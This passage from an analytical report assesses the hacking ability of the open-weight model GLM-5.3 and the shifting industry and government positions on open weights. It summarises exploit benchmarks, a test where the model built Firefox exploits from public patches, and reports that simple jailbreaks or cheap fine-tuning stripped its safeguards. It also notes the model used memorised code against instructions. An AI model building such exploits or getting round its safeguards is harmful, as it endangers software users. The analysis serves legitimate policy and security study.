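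## GLM-5.3 as a test of the predictions

Most arguments about publishing a dangerous model are hard to check because developers have rarely published one, but GLM-5.3 is a partial exception. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and people predicted what would happen if criminals obtained a similar model. On 28 August, after a two-week delay, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, whose abilities came close to those of Mythos Preview.

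### What people predicted in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, it predicted that such capabilities would spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wrote that "the fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) later collected this and other statements from the same week. On 9 April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers with Mythos would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) covering nearly all software, and that the result would be chaos. A day later Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got the model, "it would be an actual disaster".

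Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, made a more modest forecast on 28 April. Attackers would probably exploit known but unpatched flaws more often over the following months, which would raise the risk of large disruptions and data breaches in critical infrastructure. This forecast was about the effect of Mythos itself and did not assume that anyone would publish its weights.

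Some people thought the danger had arrived before GLM-5.3. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could transform their business. Lambert, the best-known skeptic, had in April compared the alarm over Mythos to earlier fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4, which had passed.

Some of these predictions are much easier to test than others. Almost any outcome is compatible with "could be severe". Wiblin and Mowshowitz made stronger claims, but neither gave a date or said how much damage would confirm them. Chmura gave a direction and a rough period, though attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

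The timing also limits the test. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were talking about Mythos in April, when defenders had only just heard of it. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Project Glasswing began, and by then the project's members had fixed many flaws. The August release is therefore evidence of what happens when such a model becomes open after defenders have had a head start of that length, but not of what would have happened without one.

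### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos

Axios reported that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws in code by letting it practise in controlled environments. In August the company compared it with Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos that only vetted organisations can use. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. It completed 130 of these tasks within six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

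On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best American models. That lag is shorter than the six to seven months Barry found on Epoch AI's index. Twelve days later, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the two assessments, and the table adds Zhipu's own figures.

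| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |

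The ExploitBench results look inconsistent mainly because Anthropic and CAISI scored them differently. Anthropic asked for a complete attack on a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and reported the share of attempts that succeeded. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. A model that often completes only part of an attack will therefore score well by CAISI's method and badly by Anthropic's. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. By the autumn the best closed models were ahead of Mythos Preview, which dates from April, so GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview and still be well behind the frontier.

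Six more successes in 410 attempts do not establish that Mythos Preview is better than GLM-5.3. If the two were equally good and the attempts were independent, a difference at least that large would appear more than half the time.

On Anthropic's other test, GLM-5.3 scored 4% on 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. This result is weak evidence by itself, but other testers also found a jump. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

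The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on tasks that more closely resembled a real break-in. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out a series of steps that depended on each other, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

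"At least once" is a generous standard, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of meeting it in ten attempts. Such a model is good enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but not for one who has to avoid setting off an alarm.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and examined how GLM-5.3 found them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed without being good at finding flaws in code it has never seen. Sometimes the memory only confirmed what the model had already worked out, and Irregular had seen closed models draw on remembered code too. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

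GLM-5.3's safeguards offered little protection. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to Claude, and Anthropic does not publish its own weights. Vonk points out that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors and omits Zhipu's two-week delay for safety work. OpenAI also competes with Zhipu, and its president, Greg Brockman, had warned about open-weight models with such skills three days after Zhipu's announcement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

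Supporters of open models have their own interests. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as Anthropic's main opponent in the dispute, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all found, as Anthropic did, that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, so Anthropic's interest matters little for that claim. It matters more for Anthropic's judgement that the release significantly increases what criminals can do, because that depends on how criminals behave, which none of these tests measured.

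### Attacks built from Firefox's own repairs

Anthropic's researchers also tried the model on real software. One had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. But a specialist at Anthropic may get more out of a model than an ordinary criminal would.

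*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Mozilla publishes repairs to Firefox's code before the repaired version reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, anyone can study a repair to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who opened it. The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

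Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably pay much more than $1,000 for the first attack. Firefox now releases an update every week. After that initial work, attacking every update for a year at $1,000 each would cost about $52,000, which a successful criminal group could easily afford.

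Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, and none worked. Ament and colleagues do not conclude from this that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic had already used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. The run took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, and would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. Anthropic probably succeeded where Epoch AI failed because its model had expert guidance and an easier target.

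These results only partly support Mowshowitz's prediction. He expected working attacks on essentially all software, whereas GLM-5.3 could reliably attack one major browser but not the most widely used one. Lambert adds that a working attack is only one step in a crime, because the attacker still has to get people to open the malicious page. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders. They advise shortening the patch gap, for instance by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

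### The disclosures of October 2026

In the second half of October, so many critical flaws became public that people began talking about "Black October". The flaws included one called PHP2Shell and at least one in GitLab, a platform many companies use to develop software. The Wall Street Journal reported that cyber incident responders were under strain. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were being drawn into the effort to patch the internet.

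Lambert does not name the AI models involved in any of these disclosures. GLM-5.3, closed models, and people working without AI may each have found some of the flaws.

The dates make it doubtful that open weights were the main cause. A flaw made public on 20 October after the customary 90 days of secrecy would have been reported around 22 July, more than five weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. A flaw found with the model on the first day it could be downloaded, and kept private for the full 90 days, would not have become public until 26 November. Flaws that are fixed quickly can be disclosed sooner, so the dates do not rule GLM-5.3 out.

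A disclosure is also different from an attack, and often means that a defender found the flaw and the software's makers have a patch ready, which is what Project Glasswing was meant to achieve. But attackers can use each published patch to locate the flaw, and many organisations are slow to install patches.

Chmura had described this danger in April. Lambert mentions an increase in reported hacks in October, so the forecast looks right about the direction so far. But nobody has shown how much of the increase AI caused, let alone open-weight AI.

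### The Binance theft

At the end of October, two months after GLM-5.3's release, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft is poor evidence that open weights are dangerous, despite its size and timing.

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). North Korean hackers had stolen large sums from cryptocurrency companies long before models could do this kind of work. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's own investigation, the attackers had spent months preparing, including through sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Some of that preparation may have happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

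The AI tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element in the hack and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. If he is right, the hack shows the risk of giving an AI tool access to valuable systems, and it would have happened in much the same way even if no one had ever published a model's weights.

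Lambert also warns against using cryptocurrency thefts to measure new harm to society, because the industry has such a long history of them that another large one would not depart much from the trend.

### "More or less fine"

On 6 October, 39 days after Zhipu published the weights, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in security incidents and agreed that a leak would have been bad for society, but he thought it would have looked more like existing trouble speeding up than a sudden change in the level of risk.

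His argument has three steps:

1. GLM-5.3 has crossed the level of capability that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous.
2. More than a month after its release, there is little public evidence that much has changed.
3. So an open Mythos in April would not have been a disaster either.

The tests broadly support the first step, and the second fairly described the public record on 6 October. The third does not follow from them, because defenders were in a better position in August than in April. Mozilla, for example, had already used Mythos to find and fix flaws in Firefox. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers could have found the same flaws before Mozilla fixed them. Anthropic's restriction, if it worked, would therefore also have led to a quiet September.

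Some evidence supports Lambert, however. Despite the head start, maintainers had patched few of the open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models, and there was still no disaster. Either most of those flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic's models rated them, as VulnCheck's figures suggest, or criminals are slow to exploit them.

Lambert received steady criticism for the post. One objection was that people in AI safety had never predicted a true disaster. Wiblin's words are a good answer to that, but Anthropic's are not, because Anthropic wrote only that the fallout could be severe. Lambert also argued that what matters is how the public and the federal government understood the warnings, whatever their exact wording. That may be a fair complaint about how people communicated the risk, but forecasters are responsible only for the forecasts they made, even if listeners understood something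 stronger.

On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert partly revised his position. He still largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he is not a security expert. He regretted not defining "fine" and was no longer sure it was the right word for what he expected, a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

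He still expected people to muddle through. So far, he had seen technology companies having to work much harder to keep people secure, but he had not seen public infrastructure fail. He saw chaos only among those who run large digital products, though he warned that this could change.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Lambert now counts a costly upheaval across the software industry as "fine", and Wiblin never said how large a "disaster" he meant, so each could look back on October and feel that events had supported him.

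### Why the harm is hard to trace

The victim of a hack can often reconstruct what the attackers did, but not identify the model they used. When criminals use a closed model, its developer has records. Saxe mentions two cases that Anthropic documented, one of which it described as the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. If criminals run GLM-5.3 on their own or rented machines, Zhipu has no records. Publicly documented cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if most criminals prefer open ones. The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that there were none.

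Attacks could also have increased without any open-weight release. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two runs out of ten, while Mythos Preview had completed it in three. Ten runs are too few to show that either model was better. GPT-5.5 was available to anyone, so criminals who could get past its safeguards had a comparable tool about four months before GLM-5.3. If harm rose over the summer and autumn, some of the increase may have come from closed models.

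Since 4 November, criminals have also been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Ament and colleagues, early results suggested that it might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training. GLM-5.3 was therefore clearly the best open-weight model for hacking for only 68 days. If a report of an attack after 4 November doesn't name the open-weight model used, it would be hard to tell which of the two it was, even if the attack is otherwise well documented.

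Nobody knows how long criminals take to put a new model to use. To use GLM-5.3, they have to buy or rent data-centre hardware, set up the software and find out what the model does well. A large theft then takes further work. The Binance attackers prepared for months, so a group that began similar preparations on the day of GLM-5.3's release might well not have struck by the time Lambert wrote his first post. Victims may also take a long time to notice that someone has copied their data.

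Defenders can download the same model, which makes the net effect even harder to estimate. Before the release, Zhipu used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects and reported 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that some were about 40 years old. This is Zhipu's own count, and finding flaws is easier than getting them fixed. But some of October's disclosures may have come from similar searches.

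How much defenders gain depends on how quickly they can act. Hugging Face had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He pointed out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face also employs many AI engineers, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage.

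In Epoch AI's experiment, the same model contributed to both attack and defence. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed an additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, making later attacks of this kind harder. A criminal who found the flaw first would have kept it secret, and counts of disclosures would not have included it.

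## Who changed position, and why

Companies and governments have had little evidence of actual harm, so they have also judged open weights by their own interests and by who was publishing them. Several have changed position since 2019, some more than once.

Statements by governments and companies mix three motives: concern about harm, commercial interest, and rivalry with China. A government worried about harm would react to new test results and treat an American model the same as an equally dangerous Chinese one, while a government worried about China would treat the two differently. A company protecting its business would change position when its own models gain or lose ground, even if no one had learned anything new about risk. These signs are only rough, because a company can profit from a position and still be right about it.

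### OpenAI and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse. It was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, so a commercial motive is hard to find, although critics accused it of hype.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a product through an API and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would pay for its research, few people could run such a large model, and hosted access made it easier to respond to misuse. In March 2023 it kept even the size of GPT-4 secret, citing competition as well as safety. OpenAI had found no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2, so evidence of harm does not explain why it became more closed. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much more capable, so the company had reason to worry more about them.

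DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an online Q&A that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed. In March OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight language model, and it released gpt-oss in August.

The shorter lag between closed and open models explains OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss better than its safety tests do. The worst-case tests could have stopped the release, and Altman postponed it in July to allow more safety checks, but OpenAI had announced the model before it had the results, so they cannot be why it wanted to publish an open model. By one count, R1 had matched o1-preview within about four months, so OpenAI's customers could now leave for a free Chinese model that was nearly as good. Altman also presented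 gpt-oss as an American foundation for others to build on, based on democratic values. Commercial position and rivalry with China therefore both favoured publishing, and OpenAI gave up little because it kept its best models closed.

### Meta's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his best-known case for open models in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them. He also openly gave business reasons, saying that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models and that he did not want it to depend on another company's closed platform. Open-weight models then lagged closed ones by about 16 months, measured against GPT-4.

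On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that his thinking had not changed much. He said that some models were becoming too large for most people to use and that publishing them might mainly help competitors.

Zuckerberg cited no new finding about risk, and his concern was about future models. He had raised it before, telling an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if a model's capabilities changed qualitatively. But Meta's commercial position had also changed. Llama 4 had disappointed, Chinese developers had taken the lead in open weights, and Meta was spending heavily on a new laboratory. The timing fits a commercial explanation better than the one he gave, though nothing rules his out.

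By August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg was campaigning for openness again. He called for the United States to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (Geo News, *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* (Sunil, 2026) described him as strengthening his commitment to open source.

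No published safety result explains the renewed enthusiasm. In practice, though, Meta still follows what Zuckerberg said in 2025, keeping Muse Wonder closed and publishing less capable models. His argument about China has changed more. In 2024 he cited China to argue that secrecy would fail, and in 2026 to argue that American companies needed to publish more.

### Two American answers to Chinese models

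Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 the Biden administration saw no need yet to restrict open weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and promoted them. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but called on the government to support open models "founded on American values", partly because they could become global standards. The plan is explicit about rivalry with China and also called for evaluations of Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 had come out six months earlier.

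Some officials wanted to keep Chinese models out instead. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several proposals from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these proposals, but some of those officials had left by mid-2026.

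A separate worry about hacking grew after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) explains that in May the administration considered stricter oversight of American models because of what they could do to computer systems. This was a response to new evidence about risk, but it mostly concerned closed models.

The main complaint about Chinese models was still copying. In April the White House had promised to help companies detect unauthorised distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). An interagency panel also approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the administration had held back to avoid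 friction with Beijing. Rivalry with China can therefore lead a government to delay restrictions as well as propose them.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and talk of a ban resumed within days. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

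Axios also mentions new fears about cybersecurity, so evidence about harm played some part. But Kimi K3 stood out for its low price and near-frontier general ability, and it was much weaker at exploiting security flaws. Commercial and national rivalry is therefore a more plausible explanation than a new danger for its role as a trigger for a ban.

### Who signed the open letter

Twenty-five companies, investors and industry bodies replied on 24 July with a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, and it had 235 signatories by 2 August.

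The signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying. They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". None of these arguments depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

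OpenAI was not among the first signatories. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban. OpenAI signed over the following weekend.

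OpenAI's decision to sign the letter may have been less of a reversal than it looks. A spokesperson had already told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating models, and both views are compatible with signing. However, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on its Chinese rivals. If so, its position did change, and without any new evidence about open weights. The month's main security incident involved closed models, OpenAI's own, which broke into Hugging Face. Public pressure is a plausible cause, because the White House adviser David Sacks had accused the leading closed laboratories of asking the government to eliminate their competition.

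The other signatories had interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since both signed although they sell mostly closed models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told The New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Even if he is right, the claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers' has to be judged on evidence about attacks and repairs.

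### What Anthropic did and did not ask for

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Axios covered the statement on 27 July 2026 in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

He separates his motives more carefully than most. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States. He considers it irrelevant to that fear whether the weights are open, since the most dangerous model might go secretly to an army. He also fears misuse and models with serious alignment problems, and there he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones. But he argues that barring American businesses from using them would not help, because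 legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei asked instead for tighter limits on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, he expected that attackers could act quickly while a defence would take years.

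In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the statement ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year and Amodei had not clearly said what should happen then. The demand for testing before release is a partial answer, but Amodei does not say what should happen if an open model fails. If a developer may not publish a model that fails, the policy bans some open-weight models, but not all of them.

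Anthropic also benefits from its proposals. Chip limits and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and a testing requirement could burden developers that publish weights more than those that don't. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that the argument about China concerns which state has the capability, and so "is not a safety argument". That is a fair criticism of the chip policy as a safety measure, but Amodei had presented the policy mainly as an answer to authoritarian power. The testing proposal also applies to American models, including Anthropic's.

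It is unclear whether Anthropic had asked for more in private. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both urged restrictions on Chinese rivals, and one unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Amodei's denial could be true if Anthropic lobbied only for chip controls, but not if it proposed a ban.

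His public position seems steady. He said it matched an essay he had published six months earlier, and Anthropic again asked for government testing when it tested GLM-5.3 in September. In June, Anthropic had also opposed the government's nationality-based limits on access to its own model, Claude Fable 5. According to The Next Web, it objected that the same capability was widely available elsewhere, including in GPT-5.5. The letter's supporters could use that argument for open weights, though GPT-5.5's developer could still adjust its safeguards.

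### Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, as The Next Web reported. The safety organisation SaferAI tested the model on hacking and sensitive biology tasks and found that it refused none of them. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and in November it published its guide with Concordia AI. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

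Both companies gave hacking ability as the reason. Zhipu clearly had the evidence first, because its own tests had shown GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability. Independent results for GLM-5.3 were also public before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, although Moonshot may have finalized its training data before those results appeared.

Pressure from governments is the main rival explanation. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought a change in Chinese regulation might be imminent. President Xi Jinping had called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech asked for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. A company that expects new rules has reason to show that it can regulate itself. Bessent's threat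 of sanctions, 24 days before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, gave Zhipu another reason to do so.

Zhipu gave up little by delaying for two weeks, so its choice is weak evidence of its priorities. Moonshot's choice is stronger evidence, because the company deliberately weakened its model in a skill that developers compete on.

Commercial interests may soon matter more in explaining why developers change position. The House chairmen report that new Chinese licences require some large companies to negotiate separate agreements, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. If Zhipu or Moonshot closes its best model and cites safety, it will also have a commercial reason for doing so.

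### What became of the ban

The administration did not ban Chinese open-weight models. In August it was reportedly considering bans on particular models (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). After the technology companies protested, it turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any open-weight developer over distillation. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, but Americans could still download GLM-5.3. In November officials were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

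The US government's new safety tests left out open-weight models. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* cites a Bloomberg report that the voluntary programme would cover only advanced American models. Tech Brew suggests two reasons for excluding open-weight models: people can remove the safeguards after any review, and American companies may publish more models if they face fewer demands.

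Exempting Chinese open models from tests of hacking ability is hard to justify by risk, because officials had already cited hacking as a reason to restrict them. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, which is a reason for worst-case testing rather than an exemption. CAISI could test GLM-5.3 without Zhipu's cooperation, but only after the weights were public.

### The House chairmen's report

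On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

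The companies' own evidence only partly supports the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant, which runs on adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

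On security, the chairmen write that Chinese models no longer stay "safely six months behind" in critical areas, especially hacking. CAISI's estimate of about four months for GLM-5.3 supports this claim, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months does not. The lag has changed far less than the capabilities of open models have. The chairmen also cite evidence that someone could cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for about $4,400.

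Their most concrete example of harm comes from South Korea, where an attacker breached several large financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. People can also use DeepSeek's models through its own service, so the case is evidence against open weights only if the attacker ran a private copy. Either way, it suggests that attackers do not need the best open model, since DeepSeek V4-Pro had trailed even GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests.

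The chairmen's 12 recommendations mostly address dependence on China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of them, including an American open-weight programme, records of which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also want American open-weight developers to have access to federal computing power. But an American open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to a criminal, so helping these developers would not reduce the misuse the chairmen describe and could add to it.

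The ban on federal use addresses a different risk, that a model might serve its users badly. Bot Mutiny mentions research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request touched on politically sensitive subjects. That is a reason to keep a model out of a power station whether it is two months behind or twelve.

The chairmen announced the investigation in April, before the strongest security evidence existed, and stressed concern about distillation (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The tests of GLM-5.3 in September strengthened the existing case. The recommendations are not binding. Congress had separately advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

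### Evidence or circumstance

The table lists each change of position with the lag between open and closed models and the evidence available at the time. The average lags are from Epoch AI, one for 2023 to October 2025 and one for early 2026.

| Change | Lag | New evidence about risk beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2 (February 2019) | No open equivalent | The quality of its text, but no cases of misuse |
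| Zuckerberg turns cautious (July 2025) | 3.5 months on average | None cited |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss (August 2025) | 3.5 months on average | Yes, but after it had announced an open model |
| Washington debates a ban (July 2026) | 1.5 to 5 months for Kimi K3 | Some, about hacking, but Kimi K3 was the trigger |
| OpenAI signs the letter (July 2026) | 1.5 to 5 months for Kimi K3 | None specific to open weights |
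| Meta campaigns for openness again (August 2026) | 4 months on average | None cited |
| Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights (August 2026) | 4 to 7 months in hacking | Yes, from its own tests |
| Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro (autumn 2026) | 2 months | Yes, though perhaps too late to affect training |
| House chairmen recommend limits (November 2026) | 4 to 7 months in hacking | Yes, but after the investigation began |

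The length of the lag explains few of these changes. It probably influenced OpenAI in early 2025, when R1 arrived much sooner than earlier lags had suggested. Since then the average lag has stayed near four months, while Meta has moved both toward and away from open releases, and US policymakers have gone from promoting open models to debating a ban on some of them.

Two other things did change: Chinese companies took the lead in open weights, and open models became good at hacking. Open models can become dangerous even if the lag holds steady, because when the frontier is rising, a model four months behind reaches each dangerous level four months later. Zhipu and Moonshot responded to the hacking ability, as did Lambert when he partly revised his view of GLM-5.3 after October's security disclosures. Proposals in Washington were based more on who had published the models, and would not have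 covered an equally dangerous American one.

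## What evidence should change a release decision

If a government decides in advance which test results or events would change its policy, it is less likely to judge models by who published them. Companies can commit themselves in the same way. The main proposals since 2024 differ on what should happen while the evidence is inconclusive.

### The American plan of 2024

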